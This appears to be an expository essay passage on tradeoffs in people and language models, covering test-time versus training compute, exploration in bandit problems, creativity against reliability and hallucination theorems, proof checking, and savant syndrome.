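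In another simplified model, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that more training can also make repeated attempts reduce failures faster. While training still has this effect, the best split of a fixed budget gives more to training than a constant rate of exchange between training and attempts would suggest.

The number of answers a developer plans to sample for each question also affects which model is worth training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when this number is large, the best choice is a smaller model trained on more data than would be ideal if only training compute mattered, because a smaller model uses less compute per attempt.

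### Newer models at the same speed

Newer models are often both faster and more accurate than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI estimated the times by simulation. The newer model would be the better choice whether a user could wait 40 minutes or 75, so it resembles a person with a higher drift rate. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from size and how much from better training.

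Comparing models on only one result each could miss an older model that is still better when time or money is short. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) examined cost at every effort level of the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and found that at each level, no cheaper model matched its score. At max effort, it scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $0.72 per task instead of $1.99. Anthropic similarly advises users that a leading model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at high or maximum effort.

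A newer model doesn't always offer a better tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Grok 4.6 came out a month after GPT-5.6 Sol, but for each of Grok's four effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol had a level that was faster and scored at least as well. A higher price per token can also offset the savings from using fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored two points higher. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so each task cost about the same.

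An average can also rise while one ability gets worse. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a separate coding index, mainly because its answers to questions about code more often left out key facts.

Newer models improve on older ones, but the highest scores can still take a long time. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort led the index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It took 44 minutes per task, while the median for similarly priced models was 13 minutes. Only one of the 73 models in the speed ranking was slower.

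## Exploring new options against using known ones

A person judging moving dots can get more evidence by waiting, and loses only time. In many other decisions, the only way to get evidence about an option is to choose it and accept the result. Someone who has found a good restaurant in a new city can go back or try another that may be better or worse. Researchers call going back exploitation and trying somewhere new exploration.

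Researchers study the choice between exploring new options and using known ones with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible in total. To find out about another option, the learner must give up a round with the one that looks best.

Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the learner has 10,000 rounds. Choosing the better option every time would bring 6,000 successes on average. A learner who doesn't know which is better could try both equally often, then stick with whichever did better:

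| Tries of each option at the start | Chance of settling on the worse one | Average successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 5,670 |
| 200 | 2% | 5,960 |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 5,800 |

If the learner tries each option only ten times, it often commits to the wrong one for the rest of the game. With 2,000 tries of each, it almost never makes that mistake, but it uses 2,000 rounds on the worse option.

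### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how cheaply a learner can find the best option. A strategy that does well whatever the payoffs are has to keep going back to each worse option now and then. Over T rounds, the average number of times it tries each one is at least about

ln T / KL

Here ln T is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is larger when the two options are easier to tell apart. If the worse option succeeds with probability p and the best with probability q, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the formula

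KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.0204. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and dividing it by 0.0204 shows that the learner has to try the worse option about 450 times. Each of those tries loses 0.1 successes on average, for a total loss of about 45 successes.

The reasoning resembles Wald's test with the two decks of cards. Suppose the learner wants to rule out that the 50% option is as good as the 60% one. Each failure multiplies the odds that it is worse by 0.5/0.4 (1.25), and each success multiplies them by 0.5/0.6 (about 0.83). One failure and one success together raise the odds by only 4%, so it takes about 450 tries to reach odds of 10,000 to 1. The learner needs odds roughly that high because giving up on the best option by mistake could mean choosing a worse one for thousands of rounds.

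Options that are nearly equal take far more tries to tell apart:

| Success rate of the worse option (the best is 0.6) | KL | Tries needed in 10,000 rounds | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 1,790 | 89 |
| 0.50 | 0.0204 | 450 | 45 |
| 0.30 | 0.184 | 50 | 15 |

The required number of tries of the worse option grows slowly as the game gets longer. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a million rounds require about 680 such tries, only one and a half times as many as 10,000 rounds.

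The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows without limit. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner who starts with 200 tries of each option chooses the worse one about 410 times on average, slightly fewer than the formula gives. But that learner's 2% chance of settling on the wrong option doesn't shrink in longer games, so over a million rounds the same plan would lead to about 22,000 tries of the worse option. Strategies that match the bound in the long run can also need noticeably more tries in a short game. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026), the guarantee for one such strategy includes an extra term that grows with (ln T)^(2/3), which at 10,000 rounds is 4.4, almost half of ln T.

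The theorem's bound is stated in terms of tries, and the learner may think as much as it likes between them. A learner who thinks a thousand times faster faces the same bound, because it can get the missing information only by trying the options, so this is a limit tradeoff.

### What makes exploration cheaper

A learner can do better than the bound if it has another source of information, such as prior knowledge. If it knows that one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which, trying either one gives evidence about both. The learner can stay with the option that seems better and still find out if that was a mistake, so the number of times it tries the worse option stops growing with the length of the game.

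More precise results also help. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) gives the bound as 2σ²/Δ² times ln T when payoffs vary around an average, where σ is the typical size of the random variation and Δ is the difference between the two averages. Halving the random variation cuts the bound on the number of tries to a quarter.

Learners can sometimes test new options where failure matters less than it would in a real attempt. A chef can cook a new dish for the staff before putting it on the menu, and a chess program can try a risky opening against itself without losing a tournament game. The learner still has to try each option, but doesn't use up real attempts. Simulations are useful only to the extent that they match reality, and someone has to gather the information needed to build them.

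Sharing results can save even more. Suppose 100 copies of a program each play 10,000 rounds with the same two options, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If the copies work separately, each needs about 450 tries of the worse option, or 45,000 in total. If every copy sees every result immediately, they act like one learner with a million rounds and need about 680 tries of the worse option in total, or seven each. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because copies that choose at the same moment can't yet use each other's results. The saving disappears if the copies face different options.

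People also share results, for example through restaurant reviews and textbooks, but this can tempt them to leave the exploring to others. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) notes this free-rider problem and describes how honeybees divide the work between scouts and workers.

### How people explore

In ordinary bandit problems it is hard to tell why people pick an option, because they choose the better-looking one more often and so also know more about it. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the horizon task in 2014 to separate the effects of reward and information. They had 31 Princeton students play 320 short games with two slot machines, each paying between 1 and 100 points. In every game, the experimenters dictated the first four choices. In some games the students saw two results from each machine, and in others they saw one result from one machine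 and three from the other. They then made either one free choice or six.

Exploring is useless with only one choice left, because there is no later round in which to use the information. With six choices left, the students picked the less familiar machine more often, which researchers call directed exploration. They chose it half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Their choices were also more random in the longer games, following the difference in averages less closely. Of 30 students, 25 showed more directed exploration in the longer games and 28 showed more randomness.

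The same students explored more in some games than in others, so people can adjust this part of the tradeoff. The students valued the extra information more than an ideal player would have, and they made some choices at random, which an ideal player would not have done.

A later experiment found much weaker signs of directed exploration. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested 236 people on a version of the horizon task and two other bandit problems. In the horizon task, people avoided the less familiar machine when they had one choice left, and mostly just stopped avoiding it when they had six. Exploring had no benefit with the payoffs in this version, because one more result from the less familiar machine never changed which machine looked better. But people also avoided uncertain options in a problem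 with four constantly changing payoffs, where seeking them out would have earned considerably more. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because this version of the horizon task also hid earlier results, which the Princeton students could see.

### Language models as explorers

Language models face the same choice when they decide which experiments to run or which other programs to rely on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested them on bandit problems in 2024, and researchers still use that set-up. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method for making models explore better without retraining.

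UCB (upper confidence bound) is a simple algorithm often used as a standard of comparison. It adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options it has tried less, so it eventually returns to any option it has neglected. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a task to. Over 30 repetitions, UCB mostly chose the better agent while occasionally checking the other. The language models usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

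*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also found too little exploration. It used two problems, one with options that succeeded 75% and 25% of the time, and one where both options succeeded 25% of the time. Sticking to one option does no harm when both are equally good, but a model has no way to tell in advance that they are. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, changed how the behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy.

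Real experiments differ from slot machines because a model may already know something about the options. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of experiments in seven problems, including protein design and the choice of catalysts. The outcomes came from a table of known results. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven problems, but none beat the average statistical method across all of them. Telling the models what the chemicals were helped about as much as one extra batch of data on average, but with large uncertainty, ranging from slight harm to the equivalent of more than two and a half extra batches. Knowledge can also mislead models, as in one problem where GPT-5.4 (an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol) and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the molecule that worked best.

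The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they mostly chose candidates close to those they had already tested. Stronger statements about exploring were not associated with rarer or newer choices. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lack the skill to explore rather than the intention. The models did explore when the researchers removed the earlier results from the prompt, but they need those results to exploit what they have learned. A statistical tool that estimated uncertainty made their choices somewhat more exploratory but did not reliably improve their scores.

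The models in this experiment also reacted too strongly to new data. Gupta and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2025, in work that Akke and colleagues review. Some openly available models did no worse when the researchers replaced the true results with randomly shuffled ones, which suggests that the models were hardly using the results.

Poor exploration doesn't seem to make these models better at exploiting known options, since a model that settles on the worse of two agents has explored too little and also earns less. The amount of exploration may also be partly adjustable. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes work that steers it by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

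### Whether the two abilities conflict

In any one round, a learner has to choose between exploring and exploiting. This tradeoff between actions doesn't imply that getting better at exploring makes a mind worse at exploiting. A skilled learner needs both abilities, since information is worth gathering only if the learner can use it.

One learner can also be ahead of another in both payoff and knowledge. Each of the 100 copies that share results tries the worse option only about seven times, so it earns more than a copy working alone. It also knows more about both options, because it can draw on the results of a million rounds. The tradeoff remains, because the group still gives up some payoff for everything it learns about the worse option.

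If the abilities conflicted strongly, people who are good at exploring might be worse at exploiting. Witte and colleagues estimated how strongly the 175 participants who returned after six weeks each favoured uncertain options, and how closely their choices followed expected payoffs. The two measures correlated at 0.64, and both correlated positively with working memory capacity. But Jach and colleagues had found in 2024, using nine tasks, that the same two tendencies were opposite ends of a single dimension. As with other abilities, a correlation across people is weak evidence for or against a tradeoff.

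It is also unclear whether exploring is a single ability. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) gave 678 people five tasks that psychologists use to measure exploration. People behaved fairly consistently when they repeated a task a month later, but those who explored a lot in one task didn't generally explore a lot in the others.

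Intelligence tests predict little about how well people balance exploring new options against using known ones. In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008) had 451 people play 20 bandit problems with four options each. People with higher general intelligence scores followed the best possible strategy slightly more closely (a correlation of 0.13). Intelligence scores hardly correlated with how much people earned (0.04) or how often they explored (−0.09). Steyvers and colleagues call these results exploratory.

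Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, makes the strongest case that the abilities conflict. She argues that childhood is for exploring and adulthood for exploiting, and that each needs a different kind of mind. Young children are impulsive and easily distracted, but these same traits may help them notice possibilities that adults miss. The Santa Fe Institute's notice for her lecture, *Transmission Versus Truth* (2025), goes as far as Kelly does, stating that there is "no such thing as general intelligence".

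In one experiment that Gopnik describes, people could place blocks on a machine to win rewards, but some blocks lost them points. Whether a block was good or bad depended on a combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks were bad, but white striped blocks and black spotted ones were good. After one bad result, adults tended to assume that a single feature had caused it and avoided every block with that feature, so they never found out they were wrong. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule. In another experiment, children were better than adults at working out that a machine needed a combination of blocks rather than a single one.

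Gopnik also points out that as people grow up, they lose many connections between neurons while others get stronger, which makes the brain more efficient but less flexible. Interfering with the prefrontal areas that control attention and planning leads adults to give a wider range of answers on a creativity test. If the same change in the brain both improves control and reduces flexibility, the conflict is between abilities and not just between actions.

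The experiments don't establish that much. Children and adults differ in many ways, including how much they know. An adult who has used many machines has good reason to expect a simple rule, and will do worse when the experimenter has picked an unusual one. The adults could also have tried the other blocks, so their mistake may have come from caution rather than an inability to explore. Gopnik herself says that adults almost always do better on laboratory tasks and that science and invention need both kinds of ability. Liquin and Gopnik also note that few studies compare children and adults directly. The brain evidence is more relevant, but it concerns how human brains develop and doesn't show that every mind has to give up flexibility to gain control.

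Bandit problems support one part of the argument from tradeoffs, that no learner is best at every problem. A learner who always picks the first option earns 6,000 successes in 10,000 rounds if that option is the 60% one, while a learner who explores about as much as the bound requires earns roughly 5,955. If the first option is the 50% one, the learner who never explores gets only 5,000 and the explorer still gets about 5,955. The specialist here beats the generalist only when it happens to face the right problem, and then by less than 1%, whereas Hoel claims that specialists always outcompete a generalist.

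## Creativity against reliability in people and language models

In one study Gopnik describes, adults gave more varied answers on a creativity test when researchers interfered with brain areas that control attention. If control and originality conflict, a mind may have to trade off creativity (producing new and varied ideas) against reliability (producing few bad ones).

### Filtering and creative achievement in people

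Psychologists have looked for this conflict in latent inhibition, the capacity to screen out things that were irrelevant before. *Faith in Intuition Is Associated With Decreased Latent Inhibition* (Kaufman, 2009) describes the usual test. Participants hear 30 nonsense syllables, repeated five times, with 31 bursts of white noise mixed in. They count how often they hear "bim", so the noise is irrelevant. The recording then plays again while yellow disks appear one by one on a screen, and participants have to work out that the noise brings up the disks. People with weak latent inhibition tend to work this out sooner, because they never fully stopped noticing the noise.

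*Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals* (Carson, Peterson and Higgins, 2003) combined two studies of young people with high IQs. High creative achievers had weaker latent inhibition than low achievers (effect size r = 0.31). In an analysis of 25 people, those who reported exceptional achievement in one field were seven times as likely to have weak rather than strong latent inhibition.

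The test measures a benefit of weak filtering but not the drawback. The score comes entirely from the second phase, so it doesn't show whether people who kept noticing the noise were worse at counting syllables. The test may not always measure filtering either. Kaufman gave it to 162 students at a selective English college, and those who had heard the noise beforehand needed 13.1 disks on average, compared with 13.9 for those who hadn't. If the first phase had taught them to ignore the noise, they should have needed more disks than the others.

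There is better evidence that weak latent inhibition has a drawback outside the test, because people in acute phases of schizophrenia also tend to have it. *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences* describes Carson's explanation that weak filtering lets more material into awareness. People with strong reasoning and working memory can turn this material into original ideas, while others are more vulnerable to disordered thinking. If Carson is right, a person can be both creative and reliable by admitting many ideas and then sorting them well.

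Creativity may also be more than one ability. In *Flexible or leaky attention in creative people*, Zabelina, Saporta and Beeman (2015) link creative achievement to "leaky" attention, which lets irrelevant information through. But they find that people who do well on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different ideas, have selective and flexible attention.

Creative people do slightly better on intelligence tests than less creative people. Across 112 studies with 34,610 participants, divergent thinking correlates with intelligence at 0.25. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement across 30 studies. These correlations are only weak evidence against a severe tradeoff between creativity and other abilities, because correlations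 across people can hide a tradeoff within each person, and intelligence tests don't measure how many of a person's ideas are bad.

### Sampling temperature

A language model's temperature setting controls how varied its output is. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the system turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of a token = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

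T is the temperature. Changing it from 1 to another value has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose only three words could come next:

| Temperature | Likeliest word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Raising a language model's temperature gives more varied metaphors when it completes "Time is a" with "river", "thief" or "weaver". But when it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "Melbourne", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 40% to 53%.

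This is a setting tradeoff, since a user can choose a low temperature for geography and a high one for poetry. But a low temperature makes a model's answers consistent, not necessarily correct. If a model assigns the highest probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will give that wrong answer almost every time at a temperature near 0.

The conflict arises because the formula does not distinguish original unlikely words from wrong ones. A model that gave bad answers zero probability could spread its choices evenly over the good ones and be both varied and reliable. A model can get closer to this if it learns to distinguish good answers from bad ones more accurately.

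### Why good predictors invent facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will invent some facts, even if it learned from error-free text. Their theorem concerns facts that no rule could predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It applies to calibrated models, which roughly means that if a model produces certain statements 1% of the time each, those statements also make up about 1% each of real text, on average.

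Suppose a model learns from 1,000 reports of lunches, 500 of which describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the data. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, about half of all future reports will describe lunches missing from the data, so a calibrated model must give such lunches about half its probability. The training data don't show which of these missing lunches really happened, and nearly all the lunches the model could make up did not, so about half of its reports will be false.

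In general, the theorem gives this lower limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to facts rises. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent and contain at most one such fact each, that the model writes without a prompt, and that the possible facts missing from the data are on average equally likely to be true. They find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent facts of a kind that usually appears several times in the data.

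A calibrated language model gives some probability to sentences it has not seen, which also lets it write something new. A made-up lunch is welcome in a short story but is a fabrication in a news report.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid inventing facts by admitting that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They start from the simpler task of telling valid statements from random errors in an equal mix of the two. Apart from small terms and miscalibration, a model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate at this task.

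The theorem doesn't rule out a program that never invents facts, such as one that answers questions from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. That program wouldn't be calibrated, because it wouldn't imitate ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training.

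They argue that later training doesn't remove the problem because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 9 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −200 |
| Decline when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

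Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. For example, if a correct answer gains one point and an error loses nine, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

Instructions that state how confident a model must be before answering would let people adjust the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that with such instructions, one model may be best at every required level of confidence. Without them, no model is best for every penalty for wrong answers unless it is always right.

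### Covering a language without invalid output

A model that often declines to answer is reliable but not very creative. Computer scientists have also asked whether a program can produce only valid output and still cover everything valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set this up as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list that the program knows. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the program has to produce a valid string that it hasn't yet seen, and it never finds out whether it was right.

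Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one program can eventually produce only valid output for every countable list of possible languages (a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The proof makes no assumptions about probabilities and allows unlimited computation. But the program's output may cover only a narrow part of the language.

For example, suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. So far, the opponent has revealed −5 and many larger numbers. A program that always names a number higher than any it has seen will never be wrong. But to cover all the integers, it would also have to be willing to name −6, which is invalid if the language starts at −5. Each time the opponent reveals a new lowest number, the same problem arises with the next one down.

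Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this difficulty is common. In their version, the program learns from random valid examples and must eventually be able to produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. It can't do so for any list where the language can't be identified from valid examples alone, which includes most interesting lists. The proof covers any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do. But if the program also sees examples marked as invalid, it can succeed for every countable list. In the whole-number example, learning that −6 is invalid would settle the doubt.

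The results are better if the program doesn't have to be able to produce everything at once. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) puts the language's strings in a fixed order and measures what share of them the program produces if it runs forever. It shows that this share can stay above zero even if the program eventually stops making mistakes. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raises the guarantee to one half. No program can guarantee more, because the opponent can always reveal about half of the strings first.

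A program that covers half of a language overall can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measured coverage within every large region of the language. If the strings lie along a line, one program can give the best possible guarantee for every candidate language. In two or more dimensions, there may be no such program, because covering one candidate as well as possible can mean covering another less well. This is a limit tradeoff, since the programs have unlimited computation. It supports the claim that no mind can be best at everything, but only for a worst-case opponent and a program that sees no invalid examples.

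Allowing a program to make more errors doesn't always let it cover more of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) considers programs that may keep making mistakes at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections of languages, a program has to be wrong at least 10% of the time, and similar collections exist for any other rate. For others, a program can eventually stop making errors but can't guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the language, however many mistakes it is allowed.

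### Narrower output after training

Developers usually train a base model further on human judgments about which of two answers is better. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues found that models trained this way handled unfamiliar inputs better than models that had only learned to imitate good answers, but produced much less varied output.

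In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested finished models on 100 real requests that have many good answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each request and scored how similar the responses were, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar responses. For example, two Alibaba models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

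Testing finished models can't show which stage of training narrowed their output, and it's unclear how narrow the output is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will be similar anyway because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence.

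There is also no comparison with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, but people have favoured that metaphor since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Users can partly undo the narrowing by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they didn't measure whether the metaphors were good.

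### Many attempts at hard problems

Training that rewards correct answers can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. They measured performance with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

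The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 90% on 70 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 on average and the base model 5. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 70 and the base model more than 99.

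Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it solved in one benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

This loss isn't mathematically necessary. The probabilities of different answers to one question must add up to 100%, but getting better at one problem doesn't take probability away from another. The loss may therefore come from the training method. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, extended the range of problems the model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can do the same if the training follows a curriculum.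 The models that Yue and colleagues tested are also much weaker than current ones.

### Generating ideas and checking them

A system can be both creative and reliable if one part proposes ideas freely and another part, a checker, rejects the bad ones. Even if only 5% of a model's ideas are valid, 100 independent tries almost always include a valid one. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid idea, the whole system is almost never wrong, although it needs many extra samples.

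A more varied generator now makes the system more reliable. If its 100 tries contain only ten different ideas, the chance that at least one is valid falls from 99% to 40%.

The quality of the checker matters even more. This table assumes that the checker accepts every valid idea:

| Valid ideas among those generated | Invalid ideas that the checker accepts | Valid ideas among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
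| 5% | None | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A checker that lets through 1% of bad ideas works well with a fairly cautious generator, but most of the ideas it accepts from a very wild one are wrong.

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof and almost never accept a wrong one. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so about 9% led to a posted result. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

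The other 400 or so have to be checked by readers or by less certain methods. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Even when a computer accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

### Where no checker exists

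No program can verify that a metaphor is good or that a business plan will work. Another language model can judge them, but Jiang and colleagues found that model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two good answers was better. A trial can show that a drug doesn't work, but it takes years, so nobody can run one for each of a hundred guesses.

Mathematics has a similar gap, because a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a formula that combines the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function. A computer verified the formula instantly, but it amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

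Li and colleagues extended the game with the secret language to a program that has a perfect proof checker and must find valuable theorems among the valid ones. It learns what is valuable only from examples in the published literature. The checker lets it avoid false statements, but it can't cover much new ground without producing trivial ones. In the hardest family of cases they analyse, if the literature records 20% of all valuable theorems, a program that produces only finitely many trivial theorems can guarantee finding 10% of the valuable ones. A program that never stops producing trivial theorems can guarantee finding 90%, even if the trivial share of its output shrinks towards zero.

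## Savants, trained experts and the cost of exceptional skill

Hoel's evidence for tradeoffs in human minds includes savants, people with one extraordinary skill and serious difficulties elsewhere. In *Savant Syndrome* (2013), the psychiatrist Darold Treffert defines the syndrome as a rare condition in which someone with a developmental disability, brain injury or brain disease has "islands of genius" that contrast with their overall limitations. Most savant skills are in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any given date). According to Treffert, these skills always come with a vast memory for their subject.

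Leslie Lemke, a blind American pianist, is one of the best-documented savants. He scored 58 on the verbal part of an IQ test on which the average is 100. Treffert reports that at 14, Lemke played Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto flawlessly after hearing it for the first time in a television film. In an experiment published in 1989, Hermelin and colleagues had Lemke and a professional musician improvise on pieces by Grieg and Bartók. The researchers found a high level of musical ability in both, and attributed the differences to taste and personality.

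### How many autistic people have savant skills

Treffert's usual figure, which also appears in *The savant syndrome* (2009), is that as many as one in ten autistic people have such skills. It matches an early postal survey in which Bernard Rimland asked parents about their children's "special abilities". Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, compare that survey with later ones by Bölte and Poustka and by Howlin and colleagues, and add their own much higher figure. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, used the largest sample. All five relied on what parents reported:

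| Study | Autistic people | Skills that counted | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 540 | Any "special abilities" | 10% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 | Current skills, including memory | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 93 | Current skills, including memory | 26% |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 | Current skills, without memory | 26% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | Current or past skills, including memory | 63% |

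Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Meilleur and colleagues counted skills that people had since lost, and more than half of their participants had a special memory at some point. The samples also differed. Skills are more common in autistic people with higher IQs, and the average IQ was 87 in Meilleur and colleagues' sample but 73 in Bölte and Poustka's. Skills are also more common at older ages, with 28% of children aged two to five having one, compared with 78% of those aged 14 or over.

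Few of these people resemble Lemke. Treffert reserves the term "prodigious savant" for the extremely rare cases in which the skill would be outstanding even in someone without a disability.

### Skill and disability in the same person

The definition of savant syndrome requires both a disability and an exceptional skill, so the two would occur together in every savant even if neither affected the other. Their occurring together therefore doesn't show that savants' skill comes at the expense of other abilities. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 100 has a serious disability, one in 1,000 has an exceptional musical skill, and the two are unrelated. Of the 1,000 exceptional musicians, ten also have a disability and count as savants. People call the other 990 gifted, or prodigies if they are children.

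Treffert estimates that about one in ten autistic people have savant skills, compared with one in 1,400 people with other intellectual disabilities or brain disorders. These figures come from different surveys, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something about autism, rather than disability in general, favours the skills.

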